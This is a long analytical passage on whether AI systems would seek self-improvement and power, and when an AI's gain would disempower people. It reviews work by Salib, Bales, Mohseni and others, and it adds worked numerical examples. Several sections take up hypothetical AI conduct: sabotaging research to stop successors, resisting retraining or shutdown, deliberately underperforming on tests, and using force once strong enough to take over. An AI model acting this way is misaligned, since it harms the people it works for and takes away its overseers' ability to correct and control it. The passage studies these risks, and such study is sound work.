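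Keeping a backup may not solve this. Salib, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, replied to readers that an altered system would want to preserve its new goals and so would not want to go back. The agent could deal with this by leaving its old version in charge while it tested an upgraded copy. Suppose *k* is 0.4, which is too low to go ahead in the starting case. If the test passes every faithful copy and catches three out of four altered ones, a copy that passes is faithful with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), or about 0.73, which is high enough to go ahead. But an altered copy that was more capable than its examiner might recognise the test and behave as the examiner hoped, which people also worry AI systems will do when humans test them.

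The simplest reply to Salib is that an agent can become more capable without changing its goals. It could buy faster processors or better microscopes, or write a separate program to predict which molecules are toxic. Salib answers that a large enough increase in speed might change a mind's priorities. For example, a copy of a human brain running very fast would find the physical world hard to deal with because everything in it would happen so slowly. This is possible, but doubling the speed of its processor would hardly change the goals of an agent that works on antibiotics.

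Salib expects an agent's goals to refer to itself, because training usually rewards a system for the paperclips *it* makes, and exact copies would compete with an agent that had such a goal. But the system might equally come to value paperclips no matter who made them, since the paperclips in training were always its own, and then copies would be useful helpers. Salib's argument gives an agent a good reason to be wary of retraining itself, but the agent could improve a lot by using tools and copies before it had to take that risk.

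### Improvement that developers order

Omohundro and Salib disagree about what an agent would choose, but the AI systems that now help to build better ones do so because people tell them to. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could, and it did so without further help. When he asked it to improve the result, it tried and evaluated many changes. The small model was still not very good, but the exercise showed how much of the work an AI system can now do on request. The system was following his instructions, so its work is not evidence that it wanted a better model to exist.

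The figures from inside the companies have the same limitation. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research and development its model Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The figure was 26 percent in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

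Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. It used Claude to investigate how people and AI shared each kind of work, and a separate Claude model to grade the results, so it was using its own product to measure that product's contribution.

METR, an independent organisation that studies AI safety, followed in November with an assessment based on an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic's research. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports that the capability scores of the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed most of the change to researchers' use of AI, mainly as an assistant while they stayed in control. It also saw some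 signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR's estimates are uncertain. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up and attributes about 80 percent of it to AI. The scores cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real gains. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

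Still, all the findings indicate that AI is speeding up AI research and that people are directing it. So far there is no sign of the plateau that Salib predicted, but this is only weak evidence against him, because his prediction concerned agents that have their own goals, understand that a successor might not share them, and can do something about it. He explicitly excluded systems that people use as tools to build better AI. Better evidence about whether an AI wants to improve itself would be an agent that gave up progress on its assigned task to make itself more capable without being asked, or one that did worse work on a successor after learning that the successor would have different goals.

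The difference between improvements that developers order and improvements that an AI system wants will matter more if AI systems take over the design of their successors. Developers judge an upgrade by their own goals, and the present system might judge it differently. Bostrom gives the example of mechanised looms, which made textile production more efficient but threatened the livelihood of handloom weavers. The weavers may have had good reasons to oppose them. An AI system in the weavers' position might hold back its work. It might also do the work well and try to give the successor its own goals, which would raise *k* even though the developers' orders had not changed.

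### What growth needs from others

Some self-improvement needs nothing from anyone else. If the antibiotic agent found a way to screen molecules with half the computation, it could screen twice as many on the machines it already had. Larger gains usually take more resources. Conitzer thinks his small language model did poorly partly because an ordinary user gets so little computing power, and Salib notes that an agent that wanted much faster hardware might have to build a chip factory, which people would be more likely to notice. At present people own the processors, so an agent that wants more has to persuade their owners, pay them or bypass them, but one that already had enough could keep improving without power over anyone.

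Other agents matter more directly when the agent needs to stay ahead of them. In the earlier example, the rival's upgrade cut the antibiotic agent's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.2. Suppose the agent thinks an upgrade of its own has only a 0.3 chance of keeping its goal. Upgrading would then be worth 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which is less than even 0.2, so the agent prefers to stay as it is. But it would give up as much as 0.2 of its chance of success to stop the rival from upgrading.

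Salib describes AI systems treating human researchers in this way. The systems might fear more capable successors, partly because developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Systems with this fear might corrupt research data, add bugs to code or damage hardware. He suggests this sabotage could keep humanity from building a dangerous superintelligence. It would also give the systems power over the researchers, which they would have sought because they did not want to improve.

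## When power to act becomes power over others

If the antibiotic agent invents a cheaper way to screen molecules, it gains power to act and nobody loses anything. If it takes over a hospital's computers to screen more molecules, patients may suffer, even though the agent hasn't given anyone an order. Bales asks under what conditions an AI system's gain in power would become a human loss. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems will seek and acquire a great deal of power and that their goals won't include respect for human flourishing.

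### Three ways people could lose power

Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. The first is *domination*, where he focuses on whether AI systems would use illegitimate power over people, not just have it. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and finding meaningful things to do. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops.

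People could suffer one of these without the others. If an AI system's power stations used up a river, farmers downstream could lose their livelihoods even though nobody controlled what they did. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The people can live well, but they have a say in almost nothing that happens. Humanity under a single human dictator would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be making the decisions.

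### Why an AI's gain need not be a human loss

A simple argument for expecting AI to disempower people is that whenever one party has power over another, the other is under its power, and AI systems will gain power, so people will lose it.

Bales points out that the argument is invalid because "power" changes meaning between premises. The first premise is about power over others, while the second rests on instrumental convergence, which is about power to act. One party can gain power to act without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and the patients can do more too.

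There are two ways to repair the argument. An AI system might want power over people so that it can use their labour to achieve its goals. It might also want that power to stop them from switching it off or building a competitor.

Wanting human labour or protection from people does not lead an AI system directly to domination. A wealthy system could get labour by paying wages, and it might be able to protect itself by keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. Bales thinks that an AI system that directs people for its own ends dominates them even if they benefit, although the benefit may outweigh the harm. By that standard many ordinary employers dominate their staff, so how badly off people would be also depends on how the system treats them.

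### Resources that can grow and resources that can't

An AI system could also harm people without wanting power over them, by acquiring resources they need. How much they lose depends on the resource.

| Resource | Can everyone have more of it? | What happens when an AI system gets more |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and methods | Yes | Others can use the same discovery if they learn of it |
| Chips, refined metals and electricity | Yes, but it takes time to produce them | Others may go short until supply catches up |
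| Land, and the sunlight that falls on it | Hardly | Others have less |
| Military superiority, or a majority of votes | No | Others lose their superiority or their majority |

Bales gives the example of a new mining technology, which can leave both its developer and everyone else with more metal. But easily reached supplies are limited, and stealing a resource is sometimes easier than producing it. And although the world can make more chips over ten years, a hospital that needs some this year has to go without if the antibiotic agent buys up the current supply.

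Resources of the kind in the last row are *positional*, meaning their value lies in having more than someone else. Security against shutdown is partly positional, because an agent is safe from people only if its defences are better than their means of stopping it. Whenever people improve those means, the agent becomes less safe. Unlimited energy and raw materials would therefore not remove every reason for conflict.

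### A model of an agent that uses whatever it can reach

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to work out when an agent would leave alone a part of the world it doesn't care about. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions need resources, some use them up and some produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions:

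U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent is *indifferent* to a region if its utility is the same no matter what happens there. Suppose people live in region H, and the agent is indifferent to it. Suppose the agent could also do something in H that would return at least the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such an action a "cheap lunch". If the resources from H would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan includes taking resources from H.

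The result still holds if the agent cares about H a little. Let *u* be the best the agent can do in the other regions without resources from H, and let *u\** be what it can do with them. Let *d* be the difference in value, to the agent, between the best and worst things that could happen to H. The agent is certain to take resources from H if

*u\** > *u* + *d*.

If the resources from H would raise the value of the agent's work elsewhere from 30 to 45, and *d* is 10, the agent takes them, because 45 is more than 30 + 10. If *d* is 20, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent will do.

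The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes *something* from H. An agent that bought a barrel of oil from the people there would satisfy it. The more alarming conclusion, that the agent would use up the whole region, comes from an example called the Bit Universe. Each region in it is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy any digit to get one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If it is indifferent to H and there are enough 0s left to change elsewhere, it destroys all of H's digits, or all but one.

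Even an agent that cares about H won't necessarily protect what the people there value. Suppose H is the only region, its state is 1010, and the people there like it that way. An agent that values 1s will burn one of the 0s and use the energy to turn the other into a 1. This improves the region by the agent's standard but destroys the pattern the people wanted.

All of this depends on several assumptions. The agent finds the best possible plan, which requires it to know exactly how the world works. It cares only about how each region ends up, so it has no objection to theft or violence. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and other agents are just predictable parts of the environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real agents could not plan this well and that real regions are not so separate. Thorstad criticises the model, among other results, in *What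 power-seeking theorems do not show*. The model is still useful for testing the claim that an agent which doesn't care about people will leave them alone. In the model, such an agent leaves people alone only if they have nothing it can profitably use.

### Why the scope of a goal matters

The agent in the Bit Universe always has a use for more energy because its goal is *broadly scoped*, meaning that it covers long times and large scales and that more resources always help to achieve it. Bales contrasts two systems that trade shares. One aims to make money, with no limit on how much, when or by what means. The other aims only to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade, which gives it little reason to want control over anybody.

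An agent with broadly scoped goals has more reason to prevent even slight interference. Suppose people's interference would reduce what an agent could achieve by a thousandth, and preventing it would use up 10 units of value. If the agent could achieve at most 100 units, it would lose only 0.1 to interference and would do better to put up with it. If it could achieve a million, it would lose 1,000 and have reason to prevent the interference. An agent with such a broad goal might also try to get as much work out of people as it could, and might want all of civilisation's resources to go to its project. Bales therefore thinks that broadly scoped goals make incapacitation and disenfranchisement much more likely, but he regards it as an open question whether AI systems will have such goals.

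Narrowly scoped goals don't guarantee safety. Many systems that each take a little could together take a lot, which Bales compares to a plague of locusts stripping a field. Taking control could also be so easy that it would be the best way to achieve even a modest goal. A group of AI systems might agree to seize power together and then use it for their separate goals, but they would have to be very powerful and very good at working together.

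### Force or trade

People may benefit from trading with an AI system, but probably not from being conquered by it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude from their model that an agent will trade with people only while trade gets it more than it could take by force or other means.

Suppose an AI system and a human society both want a prize worth 100, such as the output of a mining region. If they trade, the AI gets 60 and the people get 40. If the AI uses force, it has a 0.6 chance of winning everything, and fighting costs it 10. Force is then worth

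0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50,

so it does better to trade. If the AI later becomes strong enough to have a 0.95 chance of winning at a cost of only 2, force is worth

0.95 × 100 − 2 = 93,

and trade at the old price is no longer its best option. Like Bostrom's agent that calculates pi, it changes its behaviour without changing its goal. With a cost of 10, the AI would prefer force once its chance of winning was above 70 percent.

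Bales gives several reasons why force might remain unattractive. Like Zador, he expects that people would retaliate, and they would have help from the AI systems they still controlled. In a world with several powerful AI systems, people might ally with some against the others. Trade can also discourage war, because each side would lose the other's business. But Bales cites research by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, who found that while trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, trade with many countries can make it more likely, since each partner then matters less. This suggests that trade would do most to keep the peace if there were only one advanced AI system, but people would then have no other powerful system to ally with.

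The AI might not need to fight to cut people's share from 40 to 7. Once it could expect to get 93 by force, people would know that resisting would get them at most 5, and less after counting their own losses. They would probably agree to take 7.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that people who hope for a lasting partnership with AI overlook the possibility that the stronger side could harm the weaker one. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. If the stronger side can do damage, this guarantee may be worth less to the weaker side than what it had before the two met.

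In Mohseni's model, people who deal with an AI that doesn't care about them have two sources of leverage. The AI may depend on what they supply, and they may be able to damage it. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without people, and let γ be the fraction that they could destroy in a conflict. Let *x* be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI will agree to leave them better off than that only if

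*x* < (1 − θ) + γ.

In the version Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes the resources people hold five times as productive, people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before, so *x* is 0.2. If the AI can produce 70 percent of its output alone and people could destroy another 5 percent, their leverage is 0.35, which is above *x*, so a good deal is possible. If the AI can produce 95 percent alone, their leverage falls to 0.1, which is below *x*, so no such deal is possible.

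The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI will be limited. Mohseni replies that human work has to be worth more than the share of resources that people need, and that people also have to avoid undercutting one another. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, it can make them compete until each group accepts no more than it would get without a deal. Only those who control something the AI can't get elsewhere then have leverage, and everyone else depends on how that group treats them.

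### Why a growing power has trouble making peace

The change from the first calculation to the second causes a further problem if people can see it coming. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave an explanation of war that Mohseni applies to AI. A party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep to the current terms, because it will be able to demand better ones later. The other party may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

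For example, suppose the prize is worth 100 a year for ten years, and whoever wins a war keeps everything from then on. In the first year, the AI has a 0.6 chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. From the second year on, the AI has a 0.95 chance of winning and would lose 2 by fighting.

A war in the first year is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 10 = 590 to the AI and 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390 to the people. If they kept to the 60–40 split for all ten years, the AI would get 600 and the people 400. But after the first year the AI could expect 0.95 × 900 − 2 = 853 from a war, whereas the old split would give it only 540. It would demand at least 853 of the remaining 900, leaving people with at most 47. Even if the AI let them have all of the first year's 100, they could expect at most 147 from peace, so they would do better to fight at once and expect 390. Both sides would still prefer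 the ten-year deal if they could rely on it.

Historians have used the same reasoning to explain wars. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions the hypothesis that Germany's fear of a rising Russia was a major cause of the First World War.

With AI, people would probably first move to halt development rather than start a war. Mohseni shows that a binding promise about future terms would remove the need to halt, but it would have to bind a party that might later outwit whoever enforced it. He therefore thinks people should set up such commitments while they still have leverage. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have suggested giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, which could help make trade credible.

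The AI can reason about people in the same way. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) describes a game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down preemptively, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Peace can last if each side expects it, but hostility can also last, because a side that expects an attack has reason to attack first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise warn that both sides might have an incentive to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

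People may also not know how strong the AI is. If they would halt any system that proved too capable, a capable system that wanted to continue would have reason to deliberately do badly on their tests. Mohseni points out that this applies even to a system that cares about people, if it also values continuing. In the ten-year example, people might believe they were still in the first year when they were already in the second.

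### The middle range, and harm by indifference

An AI system that wants to use people's labour or stop them from threatening it must be strong enough to control them. But if it is far stronger than that, it may have no use for their work and nothing to fear from them. Bales therefore thinks these two motives lead AI to disempower people only in a middle range of capability, which he calls the "Goldilocks zone".

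If AI improves gradually, it will probably pass through a range of ability in which it can control humanity but still needs it. But this range might not exist, because any system able to control humanity might already be able to manage without it. The range might also be brief, in which case a system could take control of people and later lose interest in them. However, abilities can be uneven, so a system that was brilliant at hacking and strategy but poor at repairing machinery could both overpower people and need them.

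The upper limit of the range for the threat motive also depends on the system's goal. A system that wanted to finish one piece of research could ignore people who were barely able to disturb it, but a system whose goal covered the whole galaxy might not, because even a tiny disturbance could cause it a large loss.

Above the middle range, the main danger is that people have something the AI can use. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who imagined someone in charge of a hydroelectric project flooding a valley that contains an anthill, without hating ants. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote more starkly that "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Bales calls this a chilling thought but notes that it rests on disputable assumptions, including that the AI has an extremely broad goal.

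An AI system could also harm people through indifference in a less extreme way, by outbidding them in an ordinary market for the land, energy and water they need. Smith makes an exception for this in his argument about jobs. He concedes that if energy can be turned into more computing power, it could be profitable to let people starve and use the energy for AI.

One reason for hope is that AI could make the world so rich that supporting people would take only a tiny share of its resources. Mohseni agrees that this is possible, but replies that an AI with no concern for people would have no reason to give up even that share. Even a weak concern might be enough when the AI has to give up so little, so it matters a great deal whether it cares about people slightly or not at all.

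### Whether rivals would cooperate or keep apart

Some sceptics expect a more ordinary outcome, because rivals that can hurt each other seldom fight until one is destroyed. Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young monkeys alone. Jellyfish have stung people for thousands of years, and people have not tried to exterminate them. Criminal gangs can be violent, but they often divide up territory because a war would do them more harm than good. On this view, a more capable AI would be better at fighting but also better at avoiding people and finding ways to work with them, so greater ability alone is no reason to expect the worst.

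This is a fair reply to the claim that ability must lead to conquest. It works best when the two sides are similar in strength or have something to offer each other, as in the first calculation, where the AI preferred to trade. It is less convincing when one side is much stronger. Mohseni finds that very unequal partnerships in nature survive because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, after it acquired another way to perform one of their essential functions. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Domestic animals have survived, but people control how they live and breed.

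Counting peaceful relationships among living species also makes coexistence look more common than it has been, because the count leaves out species that others wiped out.

Several AI systems of similar strength might well avoid conflict with one another, but that wouldn't ensure that people were included in the peace. Competition among the systems could even hurt people. Suppose some systems leave 10 percent of their resources to people, others leave nothing, and systems with more resources spread faster. If monitors catch a selfish system half the time and take away 15 percent of its resources, it loses 7.5 percent on average. That is less than the 10 percent a generous system gives up, so selfish systems spread. In Mohseni's model, the penalty would have to be above 20 percent to stop them. If the monitors were themselves AI systems from the same population, they would catch fewer offenders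 as selfish systems became more common.

### Expanding away from Earth

An AI system could also get resources and security by leaving Earth. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that writers on AI risk tend to treat Earth as the only place worth controlling. Machines don't need air or mild temperatures, and Mars has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and many useful metals. A system that built its own industry there would need precision parts and specialised tools from Earth, perhaps for decades or even a century. During that period it would have good reason to cooperate, because a conflict would cut off its supplies. As it became more independent, people would be less able to shut it down, so it would have less reason to fight them.

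Potapov doesn't put numbers on this, but a simplified version of Saklakov's model shows the effect. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it runs, and values each step's reward at 0.9 times the previous one's. If nobody can shut it down, its future is worth 10. If there is a 10 percent chance of shutdown at each step, its future is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3. Removing that risk by force would gain it about 4.7, so it would fight only if it expected to lose less than that by fighting. If moving away from Earth cut the risk to 1 percent, its future would be worth about 9.2, and fighting would gain it only about 0.8.

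The proposal's weakness is that the agent's losses from fighting would probably fall as well. If it would lose 6 by fighting while it depended on supplies from Earth, it would cooperate, since 6 is more than 4.7. If it would lose only 0.5 once it could manage alone, it would fight for a gain of 0.8. Potapov recognises this worry and answers that an independent system would no longer need to compete for Earth's resources or evade human control, so the remaining question would be whether it wanted to cooperate.

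Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already objected to a similar claim by the physicist Frank Tipler, who thought that powerful machines would leave people alone because resources were so abundant. An agent that can get a great deal of energy from the asteroid belt may still want Earth's as well. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, roughly what a 100-watt computer uses in that time. To show that the agent would leave Earth alone, one would have to prove that it would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's resources. An agent with much better options elsewhere might leave Earth alone, but only until it had used them up.

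Fearon's problem also applies here. An AI building an independent base is a growing power, and people who see this may want to stop it before it no longer needs them. Potapov accepts that people might be unable to promise continued cooperation and that the AI might be unable to prove it wouldn't turn on them later. He thinks the prospect of a peaceful way out would still make both sides less likely to expect an attack.

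People might keep Earth if they had weapons that could survive an attack and do enough damage in return. Bales suggests that even a purely self-interested AI might then decide that Earth's resources were not worth the risk. People would keep the power to build good lives but have no say in what happened in the rest of the galaxy.

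## Whether a superior mind would want power for its own sake

An AI system that wants power only as a means to other goals will leave people alone when the risk of attacking them outweighs the gain. A system that wanted power for its own sake would have no other goal by which to judge when it had enough. Some philosophers think that every mind, or every sufficiently capable one, wants power for its own sake. Others expect competition to favour minds that do, and still others hope that greater insight would lead a mind to respect people.

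### Nietzsche's will to power

The best-known claim that living things want power for its own sake comes from the nineteenth-century German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche. He wrote in *Beyond Good and Evil* that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, and that self-preservation is only an indirect result. He called this drive the *will to power*. A creature with this drive might risk its life to use its strength, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which preserves itself so that it can play. Nietzsche never fully explained the idea in one place, and much of what he wrote about it is in notebooks published after his death, so his interpreters disagree about what he meant.

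On the most familiar reading, the will to power is a desire to dominate. Nietzsche supports this reading in the same book, where he describes life as essentially injuring and overpowering what is weaker. An agent with this desire needs others to overcome, so it could not satisfy the desire on an empty planet. Bales thinks a far superior AI system might lose interest in controlling people once it no longer needed their work or feared their resistance, but a system that wanted to dominate would not.

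Walter Kaufmann, whose translations and commentary did much to separate Nietzsche's name from Nazism, read the will to power as self-overcoming. He thought people show the most power when they master their impulses and put them to better use, as when an artist turns anger into a painting. Someone who needs to hurt others lacks this power. Self-overcoming doesn't require overcoming anyone else, so an AI system that sought it could spend its time finding and correcting faults in its own reasoning. But it might resist retraining by its makers if it wanted to make the corrections itself.

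The philosopher Bernard Reginster thinks the will to power is a desire to overcome resistance. A person with this desire must also want something else, such as reaching the top of a mountain, because otherwise nothing could resist them. They also want the climb to be hard and to succeed anyway, so a cable car would spoil it, and after reaching the summit they look for a harder mountain. The resistance can come from rock, a mathematical problem or the person's own fear, so it doesn't require other people. But people are good at resisting, and someone who wanted resistance might well look for opponents.

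An agent that seeks power as a means wants its task to be as easy as possible, whereas Reginster's kind of agent would want it to be difficult. It would have no use for what Tarsney calls absolute power, because nothing would be left to overcome. It might even give up an advantage to keep a contest going. It still would not be safe, since it could also start a contest with people just to have something to overcome.

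Paul Katsafanas argues that everyone who acts wills power in roughly Reginster's sense. He thinks human actions come from drives such as curiosity, and that a drive aims at its own exercise as well as at any particular result. A curious person who solves a puzzle looks for another one, and a puzzle has to offer some resistance to exercise their curiosity. Anyone who acts on a drive therefore aims to meet and overcome resistance, whether or not they realise it.

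This may be true of people, but it depends on how human drives work. Russell's robot has no drive to deliver another cup once it has delivered the coffee. To apply the argument to machines, one would need evidence that training gives them dispositions that work like curiosity. Katsafanas's conclusion also goes well beyond the idea that an agent must care whether it can achieve its goals, since someone can care whether they can open a door without hoping that it is stuck.

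These desires would lead an agent to behave differently, as the antibiotic example shows.

| What the agent wants | Offered a finished antibiotic in exchange for all its computers | Alone on an empty planet |
|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic, with power only as a means | Accepts | Gathers what it needs for the antibiotic |
| As much power to act as possible | Refuses | Gathers everything it can use |
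| To dominate others | Refuses if it needs the computers to control anyone | Has nobody to dominate unless it builds other agents |
| To overcome resistance | Refuses, because it wants to solve the problem itself | Looks for a difficult problem |

### From needing power to wanting it

In *Artificial Will*, Le (2024) uses Nietzsche to criticise two theories of artificial minds. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. Reza Negarestani thinks that a true intelligence must be able to keep reshaping its own goals. Le objects that Bostrom and Negarestani both model artificial minds on human beings, and that an artificial mind might have more fundamental drives that override the goals they expect.

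Urbanomic's *Artificial Will*, a book chapter with the same title, contains a bolder version of the argument. It has four steps:

1. A goal-directed system can achieve its ends only through certain means, such as better thinking, creativity and more resources. These are what Nietzsche called power.
2. Whatever end a system chooses, it must therefore pursue these means as well.
3. All intelligent systems therefore have the pursuit of these means built into them as a fundamental drive.
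4. Acquiring means is therefore the true end of intelligence.

The first step resembles instrumental convergence but leaves out its exceptions. Every end needs some means, but it doesn't follow that every end needs the same means or that having more means always helps. For example, the agent that kept the laboratory's records was better off without an upgrade.

The more serious problem is the move from needing something to wanting it for its own sake. People need oxygen for everything they do, but they don't want it for its own sake. An agent might need computers for every possible project and still give them all up for a finished antibiotic. The first two steps are true of both that agent and one that would refuse the trade, so they can't show that all intelligent agents would refuse.

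Something that stays the same while a system's particular goals change isn't necessarily the system's "true end," though one could argue that it is. Someone who wants to be a doctor at twenty and a novelist at forty needs money, skill and time throughout, but she spends them on medicine and then on writing. If she wanted them for their own sake, she would spend them only to get more of them.

Still, means do sometimes become ends. John Stuart Mill gave the example of money, which people first want for what it buys and may come to want for itself. Training can have a similar effect, as it did on Salib's key-collecting agent, since keys were only a means of opening chests. If training often rewarded an agent soon after it had acquired more computers, it might come to want computers for themselves. This gives developers a reason to watch what they reward, but it doesn't have to happen to every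 intelligent agent. Another agent could learn to collect only as many keys as it needed.

Urbanomic's chapter also suggests why Bostrom and Negarestani both deny that intelligence has drives of its own. They accept that nobody can infer what ought to be from what is, and they think that making common drives part of the essence of intelligence would break this rule. But whether machines will want power is a question of fact, and answering it would break the rule only if we then concluded that they *should* want power because they do.

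### Land and the will to think

Nick Land, a British philosopher who welcomes the prospect of machines escaping human control, argues for a similar conclusion in his blog post "Against Orthogonality". He notes that even people who accept the orthogonality thesis admit that the drives Omohundro described come with advanced intelligence. Land claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes".

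Land's reason is a claim about history, which Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." Everything living things want for its own sake, on this view, began as a means to something else and outgrew that role. Pollack finds this plausible, since love, loyalty and justice may all have begun as adaptations that helped people pass on their genes. But he objects that Land cannot know that no purposes exist outside nature. He adds that if none do, he is free to choose whatever goals he likes, including the human ones Land dismisses as "monkey business".

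Even if Land is right about the history, it doesn't support his conclusion. Parents' love for their children may have evolved because it spread their genes, but parents want their children to do well, and they can love an adopted child just as much. If evolution turned useful traits into love, music and friendship, then what began as a means can become many different ends. Land's conclusion requires all of these to be forms of the pursuit of power, and their origin doesn't show that they are.

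In another post, "Will-to-Think", Land reworks a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he opposes killing and knows the pill would lead him to do it. Writers on AI use the story to illustrate why an agent would protect its goals. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values. He can't work out in advance how they might change, because he would need the greater intelligence to do that.

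Land thinks this leaves a choice between trusting intelligence above everything else and refusing to think. He argues that refusing to think is self-defeating, because anyone who gives reasons for it is relying on thought to show that thought should not be the final authority.

But Gandhi can refuse for good reasons. Suppose he expects to save 100 lives without the pill. With it, he expects to save 300 if he remains opposed to violence and to cost 200 if he doesn't. Let *k* be the probability that he remains opposed to it. Taking the pill is better only if

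300 × *k* − 200 × (1 − *k*) > 100, that is, if *k* > 0.6.

If Gandhi thinks that *k* is 0.5, he should refuse the pill, a conclusion he reaches by reasoning. He can trust his reasoning to predict what will probably happen without trusting that whatever a more intelligent Gandhi wanted would be good. Besides taking or refusing the pill, he could look for a milder one or think harder about ethics before deciding.

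*Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), Triple Ampersand's polemic against Land, criticises positions that dismiss in advance any reason against them. The criticism applies to this argument if every reason to refuse the pill counts as a refusal to think.

Land has a better case when an agent is unsure what it should value. If Gandhi wanted above all to do what is right, and suspected that his views on violence were mistaken, he would have a reason to seek a mind better able to find out whether they were. But a machine that simply wants paperclips isn't trying to find out what is right. Land also argues that agents that refuse to become more intelligent will eventually lose to those that don't, and this argument applies to the machine too.

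### Whether competition would favour minds that want power

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution will shape AI systems whatever their makers intend. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Web browsers changed in a similar way as users moved to the ones that worked better, and Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with a browser that uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

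AI systems can easily meet the three conditions. Companies adapt them to different jobs, base new versions on old ones and imitate whatever sells. Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and more companies will adopt it.

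A small advantage in growth compounds over generations. Suppose agents with weak constraints make up 1 percent of the total and multiply 5 percent faster per generation than the others. They would outnumber the others after about 94 generations, because 1.05⁹⁴ is about 98 and the others began with 99 times as many. With human generations of 25 years, this would take more than 2,300 years. If companies replaced their agents every day, it would take about three months.

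Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean only that an agent behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others. A male lion often kills cubs fathered by other males, which makes their mother ready to mate again sooner. He has more offspring as a result, whether or not he intends to. Similarly, selection could produce AI systems that deceive people and gain power, even if none of them want power for its own sake.

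Selection can also produce cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that people would benefit from it. Animals often help those that can repay them, and people may have little to offer a much more capable system. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems are even less related to us than other animals are. Competition between groups can make members kinder to one another and more vicious to outsiders, as it has among chimpanzees. AI systems might therefore cooperate well with each other and still treat people badly.

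The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* claims that competition would change what AI systems ultimately want. It accepts that an intelligent machine could in principle want only paperclips, and that intelligence doesn't make a machine kind. But it argues that a system that had to compete and kept improving itself would not stay devoted to such a goal. It predicts that the winners would value intelligence itself, along with keeping their options open and understanding the world.

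One reason a superior mind might want power for its own sake is that an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, would put it at a disadvantage. As its understanding of the world changes, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less interested in paperclips. And it has to defend itself against rivals that pursue capability directly and have neither of these problems.

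A reply to this kind of argument, *instrumental goals equally tractable*, compares a machine that gathers resources to make paperclips with one whose only goal is to hoard them. Both need to explore space, design probes and build factories. Almost all the work is in figuring out how to do these things, and the paperclip machine only has to add a check that each plan will lead to paperclips in the end. Any competent planner already makes checks like this, since building a factory or winning a game of Go requires keeping small steps in line with a larger aim.

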